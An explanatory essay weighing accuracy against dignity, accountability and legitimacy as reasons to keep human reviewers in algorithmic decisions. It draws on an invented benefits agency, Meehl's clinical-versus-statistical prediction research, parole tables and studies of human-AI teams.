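# Accuracy versus dignity, accountability and legitimacy as reasons to keep humans in decisions

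## The question and the ways a person can take part in a decision

Statistical rules, machine-learning models and AI programs now make or recommend decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or bail. Here, "system" means any such tool, and "decision subject" means the person the decision is about. Few would want to use a system that makes more mistakes than the people it would replace, so the harder question is whether to keep people involved when it makes fewer. One side of the debate argues that an institution still owes people a hearing, reasons, a way to contest the decision and somebody who answers for it, as well as a correct result. The other side argues that requiring people to check a more accurate system means knowingly accepting more wrong decisions.

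Lawmakers have mostly leaned towards keeping a person involved. The legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) finds this puzzling and observes in *Automation Rights* that the urge to require a human grows with the stakes, even in fields such as health care and finance where the evidence for automation is good. Two cases in *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Huq (2020), show why people disagree. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake surfaced only when one person took the trouble to look. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer.

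### One agency, three error counts

In an invented example, a government agency decides 100,000 claims for disability benefit a year. Each claimant either meets the legal conditions or does not, and an all-knowing auditor, which no real agency has, could identify the wrong decisions afterwards. Caseworkers deciding alone get 10,000 claims wrong. The system deciding alone gets 6,000 wrong, refusing 4,000 people who qualify and paying 2,000 who do not. When the agency adds compulsory review, a rule that a caseworker must check every decision the system proposes and may change it, the number of wrong decisions rises to 7,000.

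Review therefore produces 3,000 fewer errors than the caseworkers on their own but 1,000 more than the system on its own. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* reports the same tendency for review to do worse than the system alone, even with simple algorithmic tools. A claim has only two possible answers, so whenever a caseworker overrules the system, she either corrects an error or makes one. For 6,000 errors to become 7,000, caseworkers must make 1,000 more errors than they correct. Perhaps they correct 1,500 and make 2,500. Some claimants in the example have their benefit only because a caseworker reviewed the claim, but a larger number have the wrong result because of the review.

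### Who bears the errors

A test gives a false positive when it finds something that is absent and a false negative when it misses something that is present, so the labels depend on what the test looks for. If the agency's system looks for valid claims, its 2,000 wrongful awards are false positives and its 4,000 wrongful refusals are false negatives. If it looks for invalid claims, the labels swap, so it is safer to speak of wrongful refusals and wrongful awards.

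The overall error rate of 6 per cent does not show how the errors are distributed. A wrongful refusal leaves someone who is too ill to work without an income, whereas taxpayers bear most of the cost of a wrongful award. If half of the 100,000 claimants qualify, the system has an 8 per cent chance of wrongly refusing someone who qualifies and a 4 per cent chance of wrongly making an award to someone who does not. The error rate could also vary by illness. It could be 4 per cent for nine claimants in ten and 24 per cent for the remaining tenth, whose conditions are rare in the records from which the system learned. Although caseworkers would have got 10,000 cases wrong, the system's 6,000 errors may include cases that a caseworker would have decided correctly.

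Huq notes that a measure of accuracy can weight the two kinds of error differently, since they do different amounts of harm. The weights can change which procedure ranks higher. If review leaves 3,000 wrongful refusals and 4,000 wrongful awards, and a wrongful award counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as *w* units, then compulsory review causes 3,000*w* + 4,000 units. The system alone causes 4,000*w* + 2,000, so review does less harm whenever *w* is greater than 2. An agency that thinks refusing a disabled person is three times as bad as paying an ineligible one would then have an accuracy argument for review, without appealing to dignity or similar values. It might get the same shift more cheaply by telling the system to award benefit in doubtful cases. Accuracy conflicts with the other values only if review is still the worse procedure after weighting, as the running case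 assumes.

### Six forms of involvement

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean several things. From most to least involvement in the ordinary case, the agency could choose among these:

1. A person decides alone. A caseworker reads the file, perhaps meets the claimant, and decides.
2. A person decides with the system's advice. The caseworker sees the system's estimate, and the decision remains hers to form.
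3. A person must approve each output. This is compulsory review: the system proposes, and nothing takes effect until a caseworker has signed or changed it.
4. A person reviews on appeal. The system's decision takes effect, and a caseworker looks at it only if the claimant asks.
5. The claimant can choose a person from the start. Anyone who opts out goes to a caseworker, and the system decides the rest.
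6. No person takes part in single cases. People design the system, choose its data and audit its results.

Advice works best when the person taking it can see the adviser's blind spots. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Such patients had done well because doctors gave them much better care. A hospital that obeyed the model would have put them in danger, yet the model was still useful to doctors who made the final decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also cites research showing that the people who operate such tools sometimes quietly decline to use them, in which case they are deciding alone rather than with advice.

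Approval also covers a wide range. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish a person who can only stop the machine, a person who makes one real choice at the end, and a person whom the machine consults repeatedly. Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer her several to pick from, or work out the journey with her, starting with where and when to go. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who can only put a payment on hold has much less say than one who can turn a refusal into an award, and even less than one who decides which medical evidence the system should have before it proposes anything. Chiodo and colleagues think repeated consultation has the greatest potential for safety and transparency, but they expressly set aside average performance, which the agency's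 error counts measure.

The agency could have the system send caseworkers only the claims on which its confidence is low, so that a person can weigh information the system lacks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes this as an underdeveloped line of research. The approach puts caseworkers where they are most likely to help, but whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which claimants get a human review, and the system will never send on claims about a rare illness if it is confidently wrong about them.

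Review on appeal requires the claimant to act. Nobody appeals against an award she should not have had, so appeals leave all 2,000 wrongful awards in place. They can reach the 4,000 wrongful refusals only where the claimant knows that she can appeal and is well enough to do it. With an opt-out, a typical claimant who chooses a caseworker over the system raises her chance of a wrong decision from 6 to 10 per cent. She may still have a good reason to do so, such as an illness that the system handles badly. A 2022 White House blueprint said that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate", as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) recounts. *The right to human decision* discusses appeals and opt-outs alongside a stronger proposal, which is to exclude machines from some kinds of decision altogether. A caseworker would then have to decide alone,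 whatever the claimant wants.

*Automated decision-making*, a conceptual paper on how people and software share decisions, recommends leaving people out of individual cases when decisions are quick, standardised and frequent, and mistakes have minor consequences. Benefit claims are frequent and use standard forms, but the consequences of a mistake are not minor.

Even then, people have shaped the result. Huq uses this point to criticise the European rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing". Engineers choose the type of model, and that choice favours some patterns over others. People produce and label the training data, with whatever prejudices they had at the time, and others maintain the system once it runs. If a right to a human decision meant only that a person had some part in the process, every system would satisfy it. Huq concludes that the right means something only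 if it requires human judgement after the system has classified a particular person. Catherine Taylor would have taken no comfort from knowing that an engineer had once calibrated the background check. Even under Huq's reading, it is unclear whether the reviewer must reconsider the whole claim or only confirm that the procedure ran properly.

### People who only appear to take part

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as in the loop when a machine first sorts the cases and the person has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. They also ask whether a person appears to be in the loop, which gives four possible combinations. The table uses their names for the combinations, and the agency examples are invented.

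| | A person can influence the decision | No person can influence the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to take part** | Manifest humanity: a caseworker interviews the claimant and decides | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk signs refusals that she cannot change |
| **No person appears to take part** | Faux automation: a website shows an "automatic" result that a hidden contractor chose | Full automation: a notice tells the claimant that software decided |

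A skeuomorph is an ornament left over from an older device, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Connecticut had an example of the clerk in the top right-hand cell. Staff at the motor vehicle office would refuse to register a car if the owner had her insurance card on her phone instead of on paper. An owner who saw a sympathetic face might think a good argument would work, but the clerk had no authority to bend the rule. The state later changed the rule to accept digital cards. According to the paper, this made the system more forgiving but no more human.

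Faux automation is the reverse. When Google launched Duplex, an assistant that telephoned businesses to make bookings, many people thought it worked without human help. Google later admitted that humans had started about a quarter of the calls and stepped into about 15 per cent of those that began automatically.

Both mismatches make it harder for a person to challenge a decision. A claimant facing the powerless clerk puts her effort into an appeal that nobody can grant. Someone who wrongly believes that software refused her claim will blame the software, when the fault lies with a badly trained contractor and real automation might even have helped. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that the public is harmed too, because people cannot judge whether they want a machine deciding benefit claims if they cannot tell where one already does. The European guidance they quote similarly calls for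 a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Checking for this is difficult because, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, one would have to show that the machine does not simply ignore the answers people give it.

In the running case, the error counts are evidence that the caseworkers do overrule the system. If they signed whatever it proposed, compulsory review would produce exactly 6,000 errors, but it produces 1,000 more. A reviewer who signs everything never changes a decision, so the review neither lowers accuracy nor gives the claimant a decision by a person.

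Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow one worthwhile role for a person with no power over a decision, which is communicating it to the people affected. In 2019 a family objected when a doctor told a dying patient the prognosis through a video screen on a robot. The news came from a human physician, and the family's complaint was about how it was delivered. A caseworker who phones to explain a refusal may also help the claimant even if she cannot reverse it, as long as she is honest about that.

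### Outcome value and process value

A procedure has outcome value because it gets results right, and process value because of how it treats people, whatever the result. In *Procedural Justice* (2004), a theory of fairness in civil lawsuits, Solum holds that people must have a meaningful chance to take part in a legal decision for it to have legitimate authority over them, and that the effect of participation on accuracy cannot fully explain why. He starts by considering the view that only outcomes matter, since a fair hearing is little consolation to someone who should have won but lost. On that view, a procedure is just to the extent that it approaches perfect accuracy. But no workable procedure could remove all error, and even a court that never erred would be monstrous if every litigant had to spend her whole life on finding the facts.

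Treating someone well in a procedure can have instrumental worth, as a means to a correct result, or worth for its own sake. For example, the agency's reviewers might speak to each claimant before they sign, and a woman with multiple sclerosis might explain that the medical examiner saw her on a good day. If the caseworker then asks for new evidence and gets the decision right, the conversation had instrumental worth. If the file already recorded her bad days and the conversation changes nothing, she has still put her case to somebody who had to listen, and if that was worth having, it was worth having for its own sake.

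People who defend hearings usually appeal both to the evidence hearings bring out and to the value of hearings in themselves, and in most settings they don't need to choose. In the running case they do, because the 7,000 errors are the ones that remain after the conversations. Whenever a claimant's account led a caseworker to repair a mistake, the total already counts that decision as correct. Defending the 1,000 extra errors by pointing to the evidence from hearings therefore counts those repairs twice. The error count leaves out the value of the conversations in themselves, so that value is the only thing about them that could justify the less accurate procedure.

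This holds only if the count includes every effect on results. Reviewers might notice this year that the system mishandles multiple sclerosis, and engineers might fix it next year. A one-year total would miss that benefit, which may be large. The benefit would still be part of the value of outcomes, so the remedy is to count over a longer period. Once the total includes all such effects, the defender of review has to say why it matters that a person looked. Huq considers accuracy, the claimant's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider social effects, and finds that none of them provides a general justification for a right to a human decision.

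In the running case, compulsory review causes 1,000 additional wrong decisions and gives 100,000 people a decision that a caseworker has looked at. To justify the extra errors, if these goods can be traded against each other at all, the caseworker's attention must be worth at least about a hundredth as much to each claimant as avoiding a wrong decision. That is not an absurd requirement. The figure rises to about a fiftieth if only people facing refusal care whether a person looked, since they are about half of the claimants. The calculation also assumes that a small benefit to many people can make up for a serious loss to a few. A claimant whom a caseworker wrongly refused, after the system had got her claim right, has every reason to reject that assumption.

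## Accuracy: expert judgement against statistical prediction since 1928

The invented benefits agency has a system that gets fewer claims wrong than its caseworkers. For about a century, researchers have tested whether real rules beat real experts, and most of the results favour the rules. Those results hold for a particular kind of question, but people often apply them to questions that nobody has tested.

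### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical judgement, an expert weighs the facts informally, alone or with colleagues. Actuarial prediction applies a fixed rule based on how often outcomes followed such facts in past cases. A fixed rule that forecasts nothing, such as giving a tax credit to everyone below an income limit, is not actuarial.

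*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the conditions under which Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules are more accurate. The expert and the rule work from the same data. The question, such as whether a prisoner will break the terms of parole, has a short list of possible answers. The comparison is based on each one's average success over many cases.

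"The same data" can include a psychiatrist's impressions as well as test scores and other numbers. If somebody writes the impressions down, a formula can use them too, and the methods then differ only in how they combine the facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 study in which Wittman used a 30-item scale to forecast how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across the five possible outcomes, the scale was right for about 81 per cent of patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45 per cent.

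### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The earliest comparison Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 tried to forecast which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. Burgess took 21 facts from each man's file, including his age, offence, criminal record and work history. For each fact, he compared the violation rate of men in the same category with the average for their prison. At Joliet prison, 28.4 per cent of parolees violated, but only 12.2 per cent of those with a record of regular work did, so a regular worker received a point. Men with no work record had a rate of 44.4 per cent and received no point. Each man's score was his total number of points, with every fact counted equally.

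Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Recht gives 1,000 men, while Grove and Meehl give 3,000 and put the smaller number down to a slip in Meehl's own book. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, who tried out Burgess's method in Minnesota, confirms the larger figure: Burgess examined 1,000 files from each of three prisons. The 1,000 is still the right number for his best-known table, which covers only the Joliet men. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints it, and its violation rates work out at these numbers of men:

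| Points | Kept parole | Violated parole | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 67 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 137 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 83 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 90 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 85 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 58 | 30 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 161 | 126 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 28 | 57 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 6 | 19 | 76.0 |

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the score into a yes-or-no forecast. Recht reports that if ten points or more means "will succeed", the forecast is right for 86 per cent of the men predicted to succeed and 51 per cent of those predicted to fail. Recht also gives results for two prison psychiatrists. The first was right for 85 per cent of the men he expected to succeed and 30 per cent of those he expected to violate, and the second for 80 and 51 per cent. Grove and Meehl note that the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, whereas the score covered every man. With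 a cut-off of seven points, the score is right for 77 and 69 per cent. Grove and Meehl describe the score at this cut-off as doing somewhat worse than the psychiatrists on success and much better on failure.

A statistical rule can be more accurate than experts and still predict poorly. Predicting success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have been right about 715 of them. The score is right about 722 with the cut-off at ten and 757 with the cut-off at seven. Schuessler reports that Ohlin and Duncan made the same kind of check on 22 published parole tables and found that the tables reduced errors by only 16 per cent on average.

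The tables also became less accurate over time. Barkev Sanders built one from federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, then scored men released in the following six months. In the second group, the violation rate no longer climbed steadily as the score fell. In Illinois, Hakeem compared the state's 1938 table with what parolees did in 1939 and 1940, and found that at every score they violated less often than the table predicted. Recht thinks this is still a serious weakness, because a medical risk score may stay the same for decades, while technology companies retrain their models constantly.

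### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl had about 20 comparisons in 1954, and in almost all of them the rule did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest later count, covers 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education, employment and criminal justice. On average, rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that the rule won clearly in 64 studies and the expert in 8, where a clear win meant a gap of roughly 60 per cent correct against 50. The other 64 were close to a tie. Depending on the method of analysis, the rule won clearly in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent.

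In most of the studies the experts had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more information than the expert. Training and experience made little or no difference to the gap between experts and the rule. Experts did worse relative to the rule when the data included an interview, which weakens the case for interviews as a way to improve decisions. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect that those results came from a mixture of chance and the experts' extra information.

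Later reviews found a similar pattern. Recht reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions, and that the statistical method did better in 52 per cent of them, the clinician did better in 10 per cent and the two performed similarly in 38 per cent. For hiring and admissions the standard reference is a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. Forecasts correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and at 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads, even if the experts knew the job and the organisation well. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Sarbin in which counsellors forecast new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores and personal histories. A formula that used only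 an aptitude score and the high school record did better for the men and about equally well for the women.

Nearly half of the studies in the largest collection found the expert and the rule equally accurate. Grove and Meehl count these ties as wins for the rule, because the rule is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the ties matter to the argument about keeping people involved, because an institution that keeps the expert in these cases spends more money without making more wrong decisions.

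In medical diagnosis, doctors and statistical rules often perform about equally well. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared doctors with a statistical rule on the same patients, mostly for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses among the patients they cleared. In eight the rule missed more, and in two it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

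The reviewers attributed most of the differences to the thresholds that doctors and rules used. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67 per cent and missed 29 per cent of the clots. A rule designed to be cautious cleared only 24 per cent and missed 4 per cent. As with wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, the better choice depends on how much harm a missed clot does compared with an unnecessary scan. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 31 studies, because 27 of them had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many of the studies, the doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made their judgement more like a rule.

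Newer statistical methods do not always clearly outperform clinicians. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), Pontén, Flygare and colleagues asked Swedish clinicians to use their "clinical hunch" to predict which teenagers would stop injuring themselves after an online therapy. The clinicians were right 63 per cent of the time. A machine-learning model with the same information, built from only 138 patients, was right 67 per cent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

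### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that nobody should find Meehl's result surprising, because his way of keeping score almost guarantees it. The argument is a standard piece of decision theory:

1. Each person has recorded data *x* and an outcome *y*, which is either 1 or 0. A forecaster assigns a prediction *p*, and a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*) fixes the penalty for predicting *p* when *y* happens. The best forecaster has the lowest average penalty.
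2. A forecaster who knows only the recorded data cannot tell apart two people whose data are identical, so both get the same prediction.
3. Sort everyone into groups with identical data, and let *q* be the share of a group whose outcome is 1. The average penalty in that group is *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).
4. The overall penalty is the average of the group penalties, weighted by the size of each group. Each group has its own *p*, so the forecaster can choose the best prediction for one group without affecting another.
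5. Apart from the scoring function, the only thing in a group's formula that bears on the choice of *p* is *q*. The best prediction therefore depends on how often the outcome occurs in the group and on nothing else about its members.

Nobody knows *q* in advance, so the forecaster uses the rate among similar people in the past. If the future is quite different from the past, the forecast fails, but the expert's experience is also a poor guide.

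Suppose that 100 parolees have identical files and 70 of them will succeed. A parole officer who predicts success for all of them will be right 70 times. If she instead tries to name the 30 who will fail, with only the files to go on, she is choosing at random. About 70 per cent of the 70 she marks as successes will succeed, which makes 49 correct forecasts, and about 30 per cent of the 30 she marks as failures will fail, which adds 9. She will be right about 58 parolees on average instead of 70, even though she predicted the right number of failures.

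The same thing happens if she may state probabilities and the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasting a 70 per cent chance of success for every man gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting certain success for every man gives 0.30. If every man gets the same forecast, 70 per cent gives the lowest average penalty because it is the group's success rate.

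The derivation concerns the best possible rule for the data, and a real rule may fall well short of it. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and 21 make more than two million, most of which would contain none of Burgess's 3,000 men. Burgess avoided this problem by adding up points, which groups together men with quite different files. Crude adding works better than one might expect. Vold found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked his Minnesota parolees in nearly the same order, and Grove and Meehl cite research by Dawes and others in which equal weights, or even scrambled ones, did remarkably well. Unlike a formula, an expert may give the same fact more weight on Monday than on Thursday.

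The derivation also allows for an expert who knows something that is not in the file. The parole officer can beat the flat forecast if more than 15 of the 30 men she names go on to violate parole. Each time she names a man, she either corrects a wrong forecast or makes a correct one wrong, so she has to be right more than half the time, as does a caseworker who overrules the system.

### The broken leg

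Meehl's example of such a fact was a broken leg. A sociologist's formula gives a certain professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Experts who resist rules often have this kind of case in mind. They add that rare facts are collectively common, because there are a great many of them, even if each may turn up in only one file in a thousand.

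Grove and Meehl answer by dividing an expert's cases into those where she agrees with the rule and those where she overrides it. She and the rule are equally accurate where they agree, so she would beat the rule overall if her overrides were right more than half the time. In study after study experts did not beat the rule, so their overrides cannot usually have been right. The argument is strongest for studies in which the rule was clearly more accurate. Where the two were about equally accurate, it shows only that the overrides did about as much good as harm.

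In Meehl's example, a broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction that a man will go to the cinema, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast will not go. By contrast, a parole board that overrides a score because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong both about the remorse and about what remorse predicts. Experts also tend to remember the cases in which they corrected the rule's mistake and forget those in which they introduced one. Meehl advised keeping a record of how often an expert is right when she says that a case is different.

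Even if overrides lower accuracy on average, some kinds may raise it. Grove and Meehl accept that many disagreements may involve no special facts, only an expert weighing the ordinary ones badly or inconsistently. In the benefits agency, suppose again that caseworkers override the system 4,000 times and are right in 1,500 of those cases. Perhaps 500 of the overrides rest on something as solid as a hip cast, such as a hospital letter that arrived after the system made its proposal, and 450 of these are right. The other 3,500 are then right only 1,050 times. If the agency allowed only the first kind, its errors would fall from the system's 6,000 to 5,600. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds, and they recommended that experts override rarely and only on clear-cut facts. Testing whether people can stick to that when they work with modern AI requires experiments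 on the two together. Pontén and colleagues found that giving the model the clinicians' hunches did not make it any more accurate, which is a small piece of evidence about what experts add.

### What the comparisons cannot measure

All of these results depend on learning how each case turned out, and nobody learns how the men who stayed in prison would have behaved on parole. Minnesota paroled only about a third of its prisoners in the years Vold studied. A table built from parolees describes men whom a board had already judged safe enough to release, and it may be badly wrong about the rest. A comparison limited to parolees also cannot measure how well the board identified dangerous men and kept them in prison. Similarly, an employer does not know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan.

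Official records may also be a poor measure of what offenders actually do, so a rule that accurately predicts recorded violations may partly be predicting who gets caught. Vold describes a 1915 survey of official reports on 38,593 parolees, in which 17.4 per cent counted as violators. Its author concluded that about 80 per cent of parolees became law-abiding. When Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck traced 510 men who had left the Massachusetts Reformatory, they found that 80 per cent had gone on committing crimes. The groups and periods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how hard people looked for offences.

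Some decisions cannot be checked against a later event. A parolee's return to prison can be recorded, but nothing that happens later shows whether a claimant met the legal test for disability benefit. The usual check is another official's opinion, or an appeal, which only some claimants bring. The invented example assumed an all-knowing auditor. Without one, an agency that announced 6,000 errors would be reporting how often its system's decisions differed from those of some group of people, and critics could fairly ask why those people's answers count as correct.

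Meehl also left out open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient or what might help her, for which he thought clinical expertise indispensable. Machines can now read much more than they could in 1954, and Recht notes that language models can process free-text medical records. But decades of scoring multiple-choice forecasts provide no evidence on whether people or machines are better at working out what the choices should be.

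Even with perfect counts, someone must decide which outcomes to count. Burgess's table separates minor parole violations from major ones. Among the 287 men with seven to nine points, 43.9 per cent violated parole, but only 28.9 per cent committed a major violation. A board that wants to prevent serious violations and a board that wants full compliance would judge the same men differently, and both could claim to be accurate. Recht points out that a doctor or judge may also be pursuing benefits that the score leaves out.

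People can also disagree about which facts a forecast may use. Vold recounts a dispute over 600 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory, half of whom had violated parole. None of the 300 who kept parole reported that their mother had been arrested or jailed, but 4 per cent of the violators did. The researcher, Warner, thought the difference too small to matter. Hornell Hart replied that chance could not explain the difference and that the score should include the mother's record. Hart may well have been right that this would improve the forecast, but that does not settle whether a parole board should hold a mother's arrest against her son.

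## What happens to accuracy when a person reviews the system

Meehl compared experts with rules, whereas compulsory review combines them. Review improves on the system only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review therefore reduces errors only if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, the number of right outputs for every wrong one.

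In the invented benefits agency, the system is wrong about 6 per cent of claims. If caseworkers correct 1,500 of its 6,000 errors and spoil 2,500 of its 94,000 right answers, *c* is 25 per cent and *s* is about 2.7 per cent. The caseworkers are roughly nine times as likely to overrule the system when it is wrong as when it is right, so they have some skill. They still reduce accuracy, because there are nearly 16 right answers for every wrong one. The same caseworkers would slightly improve the accuracy of a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. With a system that was wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would need to be 49 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one just to avoid reducing accuracy. Review that improves accuracy can therefore reduce it after the agency buys a better system, unless the reviewers improve as well.

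Reviewers show automation bias when they accept a machine's output that they should reject, which lowers *c*. They show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's output even though the machine is more accurate, which raises *s*. Automation bias cannot make reviewed decisions less accurate than the system's own, because only wrong overrides can do that. But it can make a person less accurate than she would have been without the system, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one. Whether a study finds that the person and system together do better or worse can therefore depend on whether it compares them with the person alone or with the system alone.

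### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, a system alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with a system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the system (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

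The result depended heavily on whether people or the system did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the system was better, the combination did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54) but still beat people alone. The benefits agency's three error counts fall in the same order.

In one of the pooled studies, people advised by the system were less accurate than the system alone on one task and more accurate on another. Participants from the same pool tried either to spot fake hotel reviews or to identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an equally accurate system. For the hotel reviews, people alone were right about 55 per cent of the time, the system about 73 per cent, and people with the system's advice about 69 per cent. For the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together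 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. This is plausible, but the pooled data cannot prove it.

Some features of the method probably exaggerate the losses. The method compares the combination with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to reflect some luck as well as skill, so the standard is a little too high. The experiments also used tasks and participants that were convenient for researchers, often online workers classifying images. However, the loss was slightly larger for tasks with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and most decisions about claimants, defendants and applicants have fixed options. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the data, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, so the findings apply to advice and approval but hardly at all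 to review on appeal.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that included AI working alone). AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the coding may be wrong. Even so, a different method applied to different studies produced the same pattern. The results vary so much between studies that neither average reliably predicts the effect in a particular office.

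### Why advice from a better system may not help

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI program's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The program had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but did not use the histories. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

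The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates moved towards the program's. This made them more accurate when the program was confident, but when it was unsure they did worse than with no prediction, as Moehring explained to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The clinical histories did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had something to add that the program lacked.

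Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight. In the researchers' model, a person who makes only this mistake still benefits from the advice, but less than she could. Second, the radiologists treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how much damage the second mistake can do. A disease affects 5 per cent of patients, and a certain shadow on the X-ray raises the chance of having it to 30 per cent. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30 per cent. The program has detected the same shadow and also reports 30 per cent, which adds no new information, so the right answer is still 30 per cent. If the radiologist counts the report as a separate clue, she applies the effect of the shadow twice and arrives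 at about 78 per cent. She may then order treatment for a patient who probably does not need it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a reviewer who combined her information with the system's perfectly would always add something, so it would never be best to leave her out. If she counts shared information twice, however, the system does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. When the two rely on nearly the same information, the system reaches that level as soon as it is better than she is. When the overlap is moderate, it must be better by some margin. The result describes an idealised reviewer with one particular failing, but it means that anyone who defends review on grounds of accuracy needs to show both that the reviewer has information the system lacks and that she can combine it properly with the system's output.

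### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 first court appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, the judge either released the arrested person on a signed promise to return or required a cash deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment used the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

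Nobody can observe what a person who had to post cash bail would have done without that condition, and the parole tables had the same problem. Random assignment partly solves it. The cases where the judge saw the recommendation and the cases where he did not should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without cash bail. If he releases fewer of these people in one group, he must have required bail from correspondingly more of them. The same reasoning applies to people who would not offend. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in the judge's errors with and without the recommendation, even though they could not count the errors in either group. The formula never decided alone, so for that case they could calculate only upper and lower limits.

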